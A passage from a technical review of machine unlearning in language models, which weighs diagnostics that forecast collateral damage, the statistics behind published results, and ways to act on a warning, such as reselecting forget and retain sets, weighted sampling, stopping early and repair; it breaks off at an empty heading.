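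$$\text{DWIS} = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question names entity $n$ and $\text{hops}(n)$ is its distance in the graph from the nearest central figure. A question that names Harry twice, and once names someone two links away, scores 2 + 0.85² = 2.72.

A logistic regression fitted to 28,800 answers from four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters predicts whether an answer contains the correct fact. The coefficient of DWIS was +0.89 for the original models and +0.27 for WHP, which trains the model to continue the target texts with generic wording. For GA with a KL retain term it was −0.57. The plain correlations showed the same reversal. Which facts are harder to remove evidently depends on the unlearning method, since changing the method can reverse the order.

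The researchers also rewrote questions to raise or lower their DWIS, and interpret the results as causal evidence. When they raised it, recall went from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP and from 0.13 to 0.04 under GA. But they raised it by naming more people, places and laws, which gives the model more hints and changes what it is asked to discuss. Also, before the rewriting, well-connected questions had higher recall under GA than poorly connected ones (0.37 against 0.13), the opposite of the relation in the main analysis.

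The predictor reached an AUC of up to 0.834 on questions held out from training. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen leaked fact gets a higher predicted risk than one that stayed hidden, so guessing would score 0.5. According to the paper's introduction, the logistic regression achieved the 0.834, but the paper's results list 0.799 for the regression and 0.834 for a random forest. When the researchers trained the regression on one subject and tested it on the other, it scored 0.69 in one direction and 0.65 in the other.

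Much of the 0.834 may come from inputs other than the graph. The predictor also receives the unlearning method, the model size, the subject and the style of the question. A third of the answers came from the original models, which recall more because they had not undergone unlearning. Three of the graph measures, which all correlate with DWIS at 0.97 or more, had an AUC of about 0.51 on their own. Their AUC may be this low because opposite effects under different methods would partly cancel in the pooled data. A developer who has already chosen a model and a method would need the AUC for that combination.

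SKEB predicts only what happens to the target knowledge. The researchers checked other knowledge with just one overall figure for each model and subject (between 93% and 95% of general ability retained), which can't show whether removing well-connected targets did more damage. They think the reversal occurs because many well-connected facts share the same weights, so GA hits those facts hardest. If some of those weights also support facts outside the forget set, the sharing that makes a target easy to remove could also make its removal more harmful to other knowledge.

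### Using difficulty in a damage forecast

A difficulty score is most useful for estimating how long a run will need to be. Gradients and hidden states can indicate which evaluation sets each step is likely to affect, but not when the developer will be able to stop. If MRD remains reliable on more than twenty examples, a developer could use it to compare the likely number of updates for two forget sets and scale the estimated damage accordingly.

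A developer cannot use a difficulty score, or any other score for a forget set alone, to decide what to protect. A difficulty score could also predict the collateral damage ratio without predicting any damage. In runs of fixed length, the loss on a hard forget set rises less, which shrinks the ratio's denominator and raises the ratio even if the model loses just as much other knowledge. To avoid this, researchers would have to run unlearning to the same level of forgetting on each forget set, then correlate the score with the loss on other texts, controlling for how close those texts are to the target.

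For now, a high score is a reason to expect a longer run and to test for damage during it, but a low score does not justify testing less.

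## Checking a diagnostic before relying on it

Most pre-unlearning diagnostics have had only one published test, run by the researchers who proposed them, and several of those tests measured something other than collateral damage. The table compares the main diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | Inputs | Unlearning runs needed first | Outcome predicted | Tested by, on | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
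| Distance between text averages | Forget and evaluation texts | None for a ranking | Damage to an evaluation set | Su and colleagues, Llama 8B | Spearman 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Trained auditor | 80 features of the same texts | 100 per model and method | Damage to an evaluation set | Su and colleagues, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B | $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.87 on one new topic |
| Hidden state variance | Forget set, original model | None | Overall utility | Patil and colleagues, Llama 8B | Pearson −0.71 over a few topics |
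| Variance entanglement score | Forget and retain sets, original model | None | Loss on retained articles | Wybitul and colleagues, six models of 254 million parameters | About a quarter of the damage in the least entangled models |
| CLaRE | Pairs of facts, original model | None | Side effects of editing one fact | Baser and colleagues, three models of 1.5 to 8 billion | Spearman 0.62 to 0.92 |
| Gradient similarity | Forget and retain sets, original model | None | Damage to the retain set | Kim and colleagues, Llama 7B | Right order of three forget sets for NPO, wrong for GA |
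| MRD | Single forget examples, original model with noise | None | Updates needed to forget | Feng and colleagues, a 7B model | Right trend on 20 examples |
| CUD | Single forget examples, original model | A search with five seeds | Resistance to removal | Cheng and colleagues, Llama 1B | 14 points less forgetting on the hard set |

Only the first two rows concern damage to a chosen evaluation set after a language model has unlearned something. CLaRE has the highest correlations, but they come from model editing, and MRD and CUD are about how hard the target is to remove. So the numbers in the last column are not a good basis for choosing a diagnostic.

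### A test procedure

A developer or researcher could test any of these diagnostics as follows:

1. Fix the model, the unlearning method, the retain set, the learning rate and the damage measure. Stop every run at the same rise in forget loss.
2. Compute the diagnostic from the original model, and save the predictions before unlearning starts.
3. Unlearn each forget set, repeating some of the runs with other random seeds.
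4. Compare predicted and measured damage on topics that played no part in fitting the diagnostic.
5. Repeat the comparison with another learning rate, then another method, then another model.
6. Score some simple baselines on the same pairs of forget and evaluation sets.
7. Report how well the diagnostic ranks the pairs, how large its errors are, and how much computation it took, including the runs used to fit it.

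The auditor predicts a ratio, so a developer has to know how far the forget loss will rise to convert it into an amount of damage. A fixed stopping point determines that rise in advance. For GA on Llama, the average rise was about 1.65. The auditor's typical error on a new topic is 0.07 in the ratio, which then means an error of about 12% in perplexity on the evaluation set, an amount most developers could tolerate.

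Repeating an unlearning run with different random seeds shows how accurate any forecast of its damage could be. If a share $v$ of the variation in damage comes from the random seed, no diagnostic computed beforehand can have a Pearson correlation above $\sqrt{1-v}$ with the damage from a single run. If $v$ is 0.3, the maximum correlation is 0.84. Nobody has measured $v$ across many forget sets, but the three seeds in Ko and colleagues' repeat of LLMU suggest that it can be large.

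Su and colleagues held out whole topics when splitting the forget sets, but the split they describe doesn't remove the same topics from the evaluation sets. The auditor could therefore learn from its training pairs that performance on a certain evaluation set drops whatever the model forgets, and use that in the test. This isn't a problem for a developer who always checks the same evaluation sets, but the published scores may be too optimistic for one with a new set. A stricter test would leave each topic out of both the forget sets and the evaluation sets.

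Part of the test for transfer between methods and models needs no new unlearning runs. The auditor's features come from the texts alone, so an auditor fitted to GA on Llama makes the same prediction for a pair when the method is NPO or the model is Qwen. Su and colleagues have already measured the damage in all six combinations, and correlating those measurements with one another would quickly show whether transfer is plausible. Testing transfer to a new learning rate would require new runs.

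A diagnostic is worth computing only if it predicts damage better than all of the following baselines. The weakest is to always predict the method's average damage, which gives an $R^2$ of zero. Two better ones are the text distance between the forget set and the evaluation set, and the evaluation set's average damage in past runs. Another is whether the two sets are about the same topic.

### What a correlation buys

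Suppose a developer ranks many candidates by predicted damage and flags the riskiest tenth. The next table shows how many of the worst tenth by actual damage would be flagged, assuming predicted and actual damage follow a bivariate normal distribution (both bell-shaped, with a linear relation between them). The last column gives the share of candidates the developer would have to test to catch 90% of the worst tenth.

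| Spearman correlation | Example from Su and colleagues | Worst tenth caught by flagging a tenth | Share to test to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance | 10% | 90% |
| 0.43 | Text distance alone, GA on Llama | 29% | 65% |
| 0.55 | Full auditor, lower figures for GA and NPO | 37% | 54% |
| 0.93 | Full auditor, highest figure for GA | 75% | 15% |

A correlation of 0.55 is better than chance but still a poor basis for skipping tests. A developer who tested only the 20% of candidates ranked riskiest would miss about 43% of the worst tenth. If the auditor ranked whole forget sets as well as it ranks pairs, a developer who wanted to catch 90% of the worst ones could skip 46% of the runs. The number of runs skipped would then match the 100 used to train the auditor after about 217 candidates. With a correlation of 0.93, that would take about 118 candidates. The difference is large enough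 that it matters in practice which of the two conflicting sets of correlations in the *PreUnlearn* paper is right.

However, real damage isn't bell-shaped. Under GA, a minority of passages had very large increases in perplexity. The evaluation sets are spread evenly over ten topics, so exactly a tenth of all pairs share a topic, and these pairs had the most damage on average. Much of the "worst tenth" may therefore consist of pairs that anyone would have flagged from the titles. The correlation among pairs from different topics would be more informative, but Su and colleagues don't report it.

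### Why published results may look too good

The 9,000 or so pairs in Su and colleagues' regression come from only 90 forget sets, which inflates the $z$-values. If a run happens to go badly, all 100 of its pairs show more damage than expected. For a feature of the forget set, the usual standard error is then too small by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,c},$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs in each group and $c$ is the correlation between their errors. With 100 pairs per forget set and a $c$ of only 0.1, the factor is 3.3. The similarity among forget passages, with a published $z$ of 10.6, would drop to 3.2. Grouping the pairs by topic makes matters worse, because each topic has about 1,000 of them. A $c$ of 0.05 would then be enough to bring the $z$ down to 1.5, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The values of $c$ are guesses, but the published p-values of 0.000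 assume that it is zero. A safer method is to resample whole topics and see how much the coefficient moves. With nine topics, the range will be wide.

The choice of pairs matters too, as with the wide range of effects that Baser and colleagues selected for. If the correlation is $r$ among randomly chosen pairs and the selection makes the spread of effects $k$ times as wide, it becomes

$$\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}.$$

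Tripling the spread raises a correlation of 0.3 to 0.69. This doesn't affect the comparison between CLaRE and gradient similarity, since both used the same pairs, but it means a developer with an ordinary list of facts shouldn't expect a correlation near 0.9.

Averages can hide severe damage to a small group of examples. Dolgova and Stich's main experiment removed half the pictures of couches from an image classifier. The remaining couches made up about 250 of the nearly 50,000 retained pictures, so newly misclassifying a third of them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Their new method came closest to a retrained model both overall and on couches alone. Among the six existing methods, influence unlearning and GA came closest overall but were the two worst on couches. Even with a perfect forecast of the overall figure, a developer using it to choose among those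 six would have picked one of the two that did the most harm near the target.

The remedy is to sort the evaluation examples by similarity to the forget set and report the damage for each band, as well as for the worst-affected few percent of examples. Dolgova and Stich also describe a quick version for use before unlearning, in which they take one gradient ascent step on a copy of the model and measure how much accuracy drops in each band. If accuracy doesn't drop most in the bands nearest the forget set, similarity is probably a poor guide for that model. They use the result to choose training examples, but don't test whether it predicts the damage from a full run.

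Perplexity is also a weak measure of damage. It can rise a good deal while the model still answers correctly, as happened with GA on Llama. Su and colleagues warn that a model may also keep its perplexity but change in correctness, in how often it refuses, or in how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The form of the damage also depends on the method. When Ko and colleagues had a judge model grade the failed latent answers from 1 to 5 on separate criteria, LLMU's answers scored 2.69 for fluency and 1.07 for relevance. When asked how to keep teeth healthy, for example, the LLMU model produced a readable sentence about the risks of eating raw fish. GA with a KL term scored close to 1 on both criteria, so a fluency test would have detected its failures more easily than LLMU's.

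*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for mostly diagnosing the interaction between forget and retain data through losses, gradients or similarity of meaning. The paper instead derives how unlearning changes a model's outputs, using *leverage*, a term from statistics for how strongly one data point affects a fitted prediction. The leverage depends on the geometry of the retrained model, so a developer with only the original model can't compute it exactly. Still, checking a sample of the model's written answers is a good idea whenever the main damage measure is a loss.

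### Holes in topics nobody listed

The biggest gap is that a diagnostic can score only the evaluation texts somebody chose, and the damage may lie elsewhere. In Ko and colleagues' work, unlearning a forget set about drugs, weapons and banned substances led to failures on questions about folklore, losing weight and the best way to catch a butterfly. A developer preparing evaluation sets for that request would probably think of medicine, chemistry and law, but not butterflies.

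No published study appears to have tested whether a pre-unlearning diagnostic would flag such holes. Ko and colleagues did not test any diagnostic. Su and colleagues cite the holes as a reason for their work, but they measured damage only within ten clear topics and discarded passages that fit none of them. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* relies on questions researchers wrote by hand, based on patterns in the forget set's answers, and leaves automated discovery to later work.

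Text distance seems bound to miss damage to texts unlike the forget texts, since it rates them low-risk by definition. Such damage may have little to do with topic. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied six unlearning methods on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They attribute the collapse of general ability to training that penalises every token in the forget texts, including common words that the model needs everywhere. If they are right, a text about butterflies is at risk because it contains words such as "the best way to". Comparing topics would miss this risk, though comparing the model's hidden states or gradients might detect it.

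The holes may be less remote than they look, though. The search starts from seed questions, and for the gradient-based methods Ko and colleagues used the adjacent questions together with TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA has sections on myths, superstitions, law and nutrition, which are much the same subjects as the holes, so the list of topics may partly reflect where the search began. If so, there is another concern, because TruthfulQA was also the retain set, and the model failed on subjects close to those it was being trained on. Ko and colleagues don't report the model's failure rate on randomly chosen questions, which we would need to tell whether folklore was hit especially hard or the model was failing at a similar rate on everything.

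The evidence that damage falls close to the target is more convincing for RMU. The search's seeds included 800 questions about random Wikipedia entries, yet it still ended up with questions about viruses and vaccines. The filter also removed questions that overlapped with the forget set, which should have raised the proportion of distant ones. A generator trained by reinforcement learning tends to stay with topics that earn easy rewards, so it may have missed some distant damage. But on this evidence, closeness to the forget set should predict damage better for RMU than for GA, and Su and colleagues didn't test RMU.

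A fairly simple direct test would be to repeat the search and keep every valid question, including those that the unlearned model answered well. Ko and colleagues collected only questions with the top score for failure, which leaves nothing to compare the failures with. The next step would be to compute each diagnostic for every question on the original model, and count how often a failed question scores as riskier than a surviving one on the same subject. Without the same-subject condition, a diagnostic could do well just by distinguishing between subjects.

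Even a diagnostic that passed this test would raise many false alarms if holes are rare. Suppose one harmless question in a thousand is a hole, and the diagnostic flags 80% of the holes and 5% of the other questions. Fewer than 2% of the flagged questions would then be holes. That is about 16 times the rate from picking questions at random, which would be good enough for choosing which questions to put to the unlearned model first, but not for deciding what the model has lost.

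A developer doesn't have to choose evaluation texts by topic, because most of these diagnostics can also score a random sample of general text. A topic that makes up 0.1% of a collection has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 random passages, and a sentence encoder can process that many in minutes. Random sampling therefore covers topics the developer didn't list, but it doesn't make their scores reliable. Su and colleagues validated their auditor on sets of 50 passages, and a single passage about butterflies gives it very little text to score.

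### Retain sets, RMU, repeated requests and large models

The auditor has no feature that describes the retain set, so it predicts the same damage whether the developer protects the right knowledge, the wrong knowledge or none. Chang and Lee's results show that the choice of retain set can matter a lot, and *GRACE* (2026) adds further evidence. It uses gradients to select both the forget set and the retain set from a larger collection, which improved utility in most of the settings tried, across two model families and four unlearning methods. Swapping the sets between selection methods showed that better retain sets alone couldn't explain the improvement. Both sets evidently matter, so a diagnostic that looks at only one of them leaves out relevant information.

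*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) defines a measure that includes the retain set. The measure, entanglement, is the size of the forget gradient's component in the space spanned by the retain gradients. In a model with two weights, if the retain gradients span only the first weight's direction, a forget gradient of (3, 1) has an entanglement of 3. The remaining component, (0, 1), doesn't affect the retain loss to first order. The measure doesn't cover knowledge outside the retain set. One can test whether any diagnostic accounts for the retain set by changing that set, keeping the forget and evaluation sets fixed, and checking whether the predicted damage changes in the same way as the measured damage.

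For RMU, the easiest test is probably to use the models behind *RippleBench*. Rinberg and colleagues used unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already released, including one made with RMU and one made with a variant of it. The benchmark has about 2,600 to 2,750 questions at each step of distance from the target. Someone could compute text distances, hidden states and gradients for these topics on the original model and compare them with the measured losses, without running any unlearning. A useful diagnostic would have to predict those losses better than the benchmark's own distance does. Because all eight models were trained to forget the same subject, this would test how well a diagnostic ranks evaluation topics, but not how well it ranks forget sets.

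Damage can also build up over repeated deletion requests. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares one request with a long series on Yi-6B, an open model. At the lowest learning rate tested, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 54.0% after one request under GA, and to 14.4% after 100. With a KL retain term added, it was 58.5% after one request and 3.2% after 100. The retain term therefore reduced the damage from one request but increased it over 100, while NPO stayed near 64% throughout. A diagnostic that ranks methods correctly for single requests may thus rank them wrongly for a series. Diagnostics that use the model can at least be rerun on its current weights, whereas those based on text alone give a request the same score whether it is the first or the hundredth.

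The largest model in the table of diagnostics has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models that big companies deploy. The results may not carry over, in either direction. A first test could check whether damage to a small model correctly ranks the evaluation sets for a large model from the same family.

### Whether the damage lasts

All of these tests treat damage as a single number measured right after unlearning. Xu and colleagues asked whether a short round of further training would undo it. Let $E$ be a model's score on some task, with weights $\theta_0$ originally, $\theta_u$ after unlearning and $\theta_r$ after this relearning. They call a collapse reversible if

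$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0),$$

and irreversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0).$$

The table shows some of their results for Yi-6B, which started at 65.5% accuracy on the retain set and 78.9% on the forget set. Each cell gives the accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning, apparently on the forgotten texts.

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Retain set | Forget set |
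|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with KL term | 0.000003 | 1 | 58.5% → 65.3% | 71.0% → 77.6% |
| GA with KL term | 0.000005 | 100 | 6.2% → 64.8% | 9.1% → 81.1% |
| GA with KL term | 0.00003 | 100 | 6.2% → 1.6% | 9.0% → 1.7% |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 100 | 52.3% → 65.5% | 51.0% → 82.7% |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 100 | 37.9% → 45.6% | 37.8% → 57.0% |

The second and third rows have the same method, the same number of requests and, to within a tenth of a point, the same damage, but one model recovered almost completely and the other never did. (The repeated 6.2% is probably what a collapsed model scores by producing the same common token every time.) The difference came from the learning rate. A diagnostic that predicted both damage figures exactly would not have distinguished the two cases. The same happened on Qwen2.5-7B with six requests. GA reduced its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 80.1%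 to zero at two learning rates, and relearning brought it back to 83.2% at the lower rate and 1.1% at the higher.

Xu and colleagues explain this by comparing hidden states before and after unlearning. In the reversible cases, the main directions in the hidden states barely moved, and small changes near the output were enough to ruin the model's predictions. In the irreversible cases, the hidden states had shifted in many layers. This comparison requires the unlearned model, so it can't predict damage in advance. But because the learning rate and the number of requests had so much influence, a forecast of *lasting* damage would need them as inputs.

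Finding that damage is reversible is only partly reassuring, because wherever the retain set recovered in these runs, the forget set recovered too, often to above its original level. Xu and colleagues found that relearning on retained or unrelated texts also restored the hidden states, so leaving the forgotten texts out of relearning may not prevent this. A developer wants permanent loss of the target and full recovery of everything else, and no run on Yi-6B came close to that.

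Some lost answers may be recoverable without training. Zhang and colleagues recovered a good part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by emphasising certain words of the question, with the weights unchanged. They tested this on the target knowledge. If collateral losses behave the same way, the measured damage depends partly on how the tester words the question, so it makes sense to ask each question in several ways.

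With moderate extra work, a test of a diagnostic could also check whether the damage and the unlearning last. After measuring the damage, the tester would briefly fine-tune a few of the unlearned models on unrelated text, then record how much of the damage remains and how much of the unlearning target returns. Nobody has yet tried to predict the remaining damage, which is a separate quantity from the damage measured at first.

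## Acting on a warning

A developer whose forecast shows heavy damage can change the forget set, protect the knowledge at risk, switch to a gentler unlearning method, or decline the request. Experiments have tested what these responses do in general, but none started from a damage forecast, so a developer has to guess how well a response would work after a particular warning.

### Changing the forget set

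Many requests leave some choice. If a safety team wants a model to stop explaining a hazardous technique, somebody has to pick the texts to train on. Patil and colleagues reduced the damage by dropping outliers from a forget set they already had, whereas *GRACE* builds both sets from a few examples of unwanted output:

1. Average the gradients of 10 or 20 such examples to get the forget direction.
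2. Rank every example in a large collection by the cosine between its gradient and the forget direction, and keep the top 400 or 800 as candidates.
3. Pick forget examples from the candidates one at a time, always taking the one that best matches whatever part of the forget direction the earlier picks don't cover. This avoids near-duplicates, since a second copy adds little.
4. For the retain set, discard all the candidates and remove the component along the forget direction from every remaining gradient. Sort the results into 10 or 20 clusters and take ten typical examples from each.

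The researchers hid 100 Harry Potter examples among 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. They fine-tuned two models on these mixtures, then applied four unlearning methods. For comparison, they also chose the forget and retain sets by text embedding and with RASLIK, an older method that puts the examples with the most similar gradients in the forget set and those with the least similar in the retain set. The table gives the utility of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out examples, averaged over the two collections.

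| Unlearning method | Text embeddings | RASLIK | *GRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain term | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.460 |
| SimNPO | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.460 |
| RMU | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.265 |

Forgetting hardly depended on how the researchers chose the sets. For any one unlearning method, the average forget score varied by at most 0.012. The gain in utility was large only for GA. Under SimNPO and RMU, it was at most 0.025 over the better alternative, which is less than the standard deviations. Under NPO, the text embeddings gave higher utility.

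Most of the benefit came from the retain set. With SimNPO on Llama, swapping in RASLIK's retain set lowered utility from 0.57 to 0.51 on biosecurity and from 0.48 to 0.42 on Harry Potter. Swapping in RASLIK's forget set lowered it by only 0.02 and 0.03. This helps a developer with a deletion request, who can't change the forget set but can still use the last step to choose what to retain.

Two details make the method look less careful than its scores do. On Harry Potter, only 42 of the 90 forget examples it retrieved for Llama were on topic, so nearly half of the final forget set was unrelated text. The last step also discards every candidate, which leaves several hundred examples with gradients close to the target in neither set. Some of these are forget examples that the selection missed, but the rest are probably the harmless texts most exposed to damage, which the utility score doesn't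 measure separately.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested a forget set that exactly matches what the model is meant to forget. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, requires a developer to stop a model from reciting 50 chosen songs or books without affecting its recall of others. They split each work into 100-character passages and counted a passage as extractable if the model assigned it a probability of at least 0.001 when given the preceding 100 characters. They built three forget sets by searching training corpora for matching text, and a fourth from the same passages they would later test.

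With SimNPO on six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the search-based sets removed 21% to 22% of the extractable passages in the works requested for removal and 23% to 26% of those in other works. The fourth set removed 99.4% of the requested passages and 86.3% of the others. It also lowered the average over six general benchmarks by 5.5 percentage points. The largest drop was 37.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems.

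Better coverage of the target evidently did not make the removal selective. The comparison is partly confounded because the forget sets differed in size, and larger ones meant more weight updates. A developer might also not mind a model losing its ability to recite other people's lyrics. But accuracy on factual questions about the works also fell, by 6.5 points on average and by 21.9 on Qwen3-8B, although the removal was not meant to affect it.

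### Protecting the nearest knowledge

If damage falls mostly on texts close to the forget set, it makes sense to train on those texts more often. *What Should LLMs Forget* does this as one part of KARU, an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning. It measures how far the hidden state $h_x$ of a retain example lies from the forget set:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x - \mu_f)^\top\, \Sigma_f^{-1}\,(h_x - \mu_f)},$$

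where $\mu_f$ is the average hidden state of the forget examples and $\Sigma_f$ describes how they vary around it. Dividing by the variation means that a difference counts for less in directions where the forget examples themselves differ widely. KARU then sorts the retain set $R$ from nearest to furthest and draws each example with a probability proportional to

$$w(x) = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\alpha |R|}\right).$$

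Here $\alpha$ is the share of the retain set that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much. One of the main experiments seems to set $\alpha$ to 10% and $\beta$ to 3. With those settings and 1,000 retain examples, the nearest example has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and everything from the 100th on has 1. The nearest tenth then makes up about 22% of the draws instead of 10%, which is a mild change.

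The weighting relies on the link that the researchers found between closeness to the forget set and loss of answer quality. They also checked whether the distances shift during training, which would make a ranking computed beforehand useless. For 95% of the examples, the distances changed by less than 2.8%, and the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.998 across training steps. However, the researchers chose this distance over two simpler ones because it best separated forget examples from retain examples, and it may not be the best at ranking retain examples by damage. The hidden states also came from a model that had already learned to refuse the forget questions, so a developer working from the original model would have to assume that this early training changes little.

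The researchers' ablation adds the sampling last, which isolates its effect. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on RWKU, a benchmark about forgetting famous people. All scores measure overlap with the correct answers. The neighbour score covers related facts that the model should keep.

| Version | Forget score (lower is better) | Adversarial prompts only | Neighbour score |
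|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, even sampling | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, weighted sampling | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, even sampling | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, weighted sampling | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

The weighted sampling recovered about a quarter of the neighbour score lost to unlearning. The forget score hardly changed on average, but adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out the forgotten facts indirectly, recovered more of them under both algorithms. Under GRPO, the sampling did little more than repair harm from another part of KARU, which flattens the model's predictions about the target. The older method that KARU builds on had neither part, and its neighbour score was 71.9.

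This is the most direct evidence that a distance computed in advance can guide which examples to protect. A control that gave the same extra weight to a random tenth of the retain set would make it more convincing. Reweighting works only on examples already in the retain set. In Dolgova and Stich's theory, even perfect protection of those examples leaves other texts near the forget set vulnerable, so a developer should add texts from the area at risk as well as sample the existing ones more often.

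### A different method, or a gentler run

Changing the algorithm can have a much bigger effect than changing the data. Jha and colleagues tested three methods with the same forget sets on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The table shows the results for one of their search-based sets and for the set made from the test passages.

| Forget set | Method | Requested passages removed | Other passages removed | General benchmarks (points) |
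|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search-based | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search-based | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

On the test passages, switching from SimNPO to UNDIAL would have preserved five points of general ability without reducing forgetting, but it would have done almost nothing to limit damage to the other songs and books. The search-based set looked harmless under SimNPO mainly because SimNPO removed so little with it, so developers have to compare methods at equal forgetting. A new method also needs a new forecast, since the share of other passages removed with the search-based set ranged from 18.7% to 83.5% across methods.

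*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) limits which parts of the model change. It scores each neuron's importance for the forget set and for the retain set, then prioritizes neurons that matter much more for the forget set. It reports less collateral damage across eleven experimental settings.

The simplest adjustment is to stop unlearning earlier. The LLMU checkpoints that Ko and colleagues saved show how much this can help. A classifier checked the answers to the 50 harmful prompts, and the harm score is the share it flagged.

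| Training step | Harm score | Mean score on adjacent questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.54 | 7.155 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 7.012 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0.00 | 3.447 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 7.261 on the adjacent questions, so over 90% of the drop came in the last 140 steps. Those steps removed the remaining harm score of 0.04, or two answers out of 50. A developer could have stopped at step 600 and blocked those two answers with a filter or refusal training. This wouldn't remove the knowledge, so it wouldn't satisfy someone worried about users with access to the weights. For many other purposes it would be a very good compromise, even though the model from step 600 still had latent holes.

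### A pilot, or a different request

When the forecasts disagree or the stakes are high, a small pilot run is more useful than another diagnostic. Judging by the figures from LLMU, a developer who stopped a pilot at step 600 would have seen almost none of the damage on the adjacent questions, so it is safer to unlearn a random part of the forget set to the level of forgetting that the full run has to reach. This probably underestimates the damage, since larger forget sets tend to do more harm. For forget sets as small as the 50 passages in the study by Su and colleagues, there is no point in a pilot, because the full run takes only about 60 updates.

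If the pilot goes badly too, the developer can still decline the request as it stands and offer something narrower. CleanSlate distinguishes reciting a book from knowing what happens in it. A publisher who wants only the recitation to stop may be satisfied with an output filter that catches long verbatim passages, which doesn't require changing the weights. If a request mixes unrelated topics, the developer can ask the requester to split it. This would also suit *GRACE*, which assumes that the examples share a fairly coherent forget direction. The developer would need legal advice before offering a filter to someone with a legal right to deletion.

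### Repairing holes afterwards

Another option is to skip these steps, run the unlearning, and fix whatever breaks. Ko and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on the LLMU model. In the quicker one, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the adjacent questions and the latent holes they had found, using either the ordinary training loss or a KL penalty towards the original model. In the slower one, they went back to the original model and unlearned it again with the holes in the retain set. The new retain set had 600 latent questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA, for the same total of 817 as before. They then searched for new holes and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

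| Model | Harm score | Mean score on adjacent questions | Newly found latent questions scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, no repair | 0.00 | 3.453 | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary loss | 0.10 | 7.491 | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.90 | 7.233 | 15.0% |
| Unlearned again, round 1 | 0.00 | 6.149 | 87.1% |
| Unlearned again, round 2 | 0.00 | 2.447 | 94.9% |
| Unlearned again, round 3 | 0.00 | 4.658 | 91.7% |

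Fine-tuning restored all of the adjacent answers, but also some or most of the harmful ones. With the KL penalty, the model again answered 45 of the 50 harmful prompts, so the repair mostly undid the unlearning. That model also had the fewest new holes, presumably for the same reason. Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten material even when the holes don't overlap with it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that excludes the target.

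Each further round of unlearning kept the harm score at zero, but the search found new holes every time. The last column may overstate the problem, because the search selects for failures and can't show whether the holes became rarer. The adjacent scores are more informative, and they fell from 6.149 to 2.447 before rising to 4.658. Chance alone could explain swings of that size, since the standard deviation across repeated runs was about 2 in a related experiment. One run per round is too few to tell whether the repeated rounds helped.

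After the first round, Ko and colleagues checked the 600 latent questions they had added to the retain set. The average score had risen only from 1.109 to 2.247, and 62% of the questions still scored below 2. The 100 adjacent questions did better, with 12% below 2. The model may not have trained on the latent questions enough. The batch size was two, so if each step drew two retain examples, a run of about 740 steps would have covered each of the 817 examples less than twice on average.

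### Whether earlier protection would do better

Ko and colleagues call for protection that starts before the damage, and their second repair comes close to this. Each round started from the undamaged model with protection in place before the first update, and only the list of questions came from an earlier failure. The results suggest that early protection keeps harmful answers from returning, because there is no later fine-tuning to bring them back, but they provide no evidence that it prevents new collateral damage.

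A forecast might still produce a better list than a search. A search finds individual questions that one particular model failed, whereas a good forecast would identify whole areas of knowledge, and the developer could sample many texts from each. In ordinary fine-tuning, Jin and Ren found that replaying examples flagged by a forecaster prevented far more forgetting than replaying random ones.

No published study appears to have tested this for knowledge holes. KARU comes close, but its researchers tested neighbour questions from a benchmark and did not search for holes. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) flag entities at risk before unlearning but repair the damage only afterwards, and they report restoring most of the damaged knowledge.

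The experiment would be a straightforward comparison of three retain sets of equal size: one random, one made up of the nearest texts, and one chosen by the diagnostic. Researchers would run unlearning several times with each set, using different seeds and stopping every run at the same level of forgetting. They would then measure how often each model fails on a random sample of harmless questions, and run the same search for holes on every model.

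### A worked case with invented numbers

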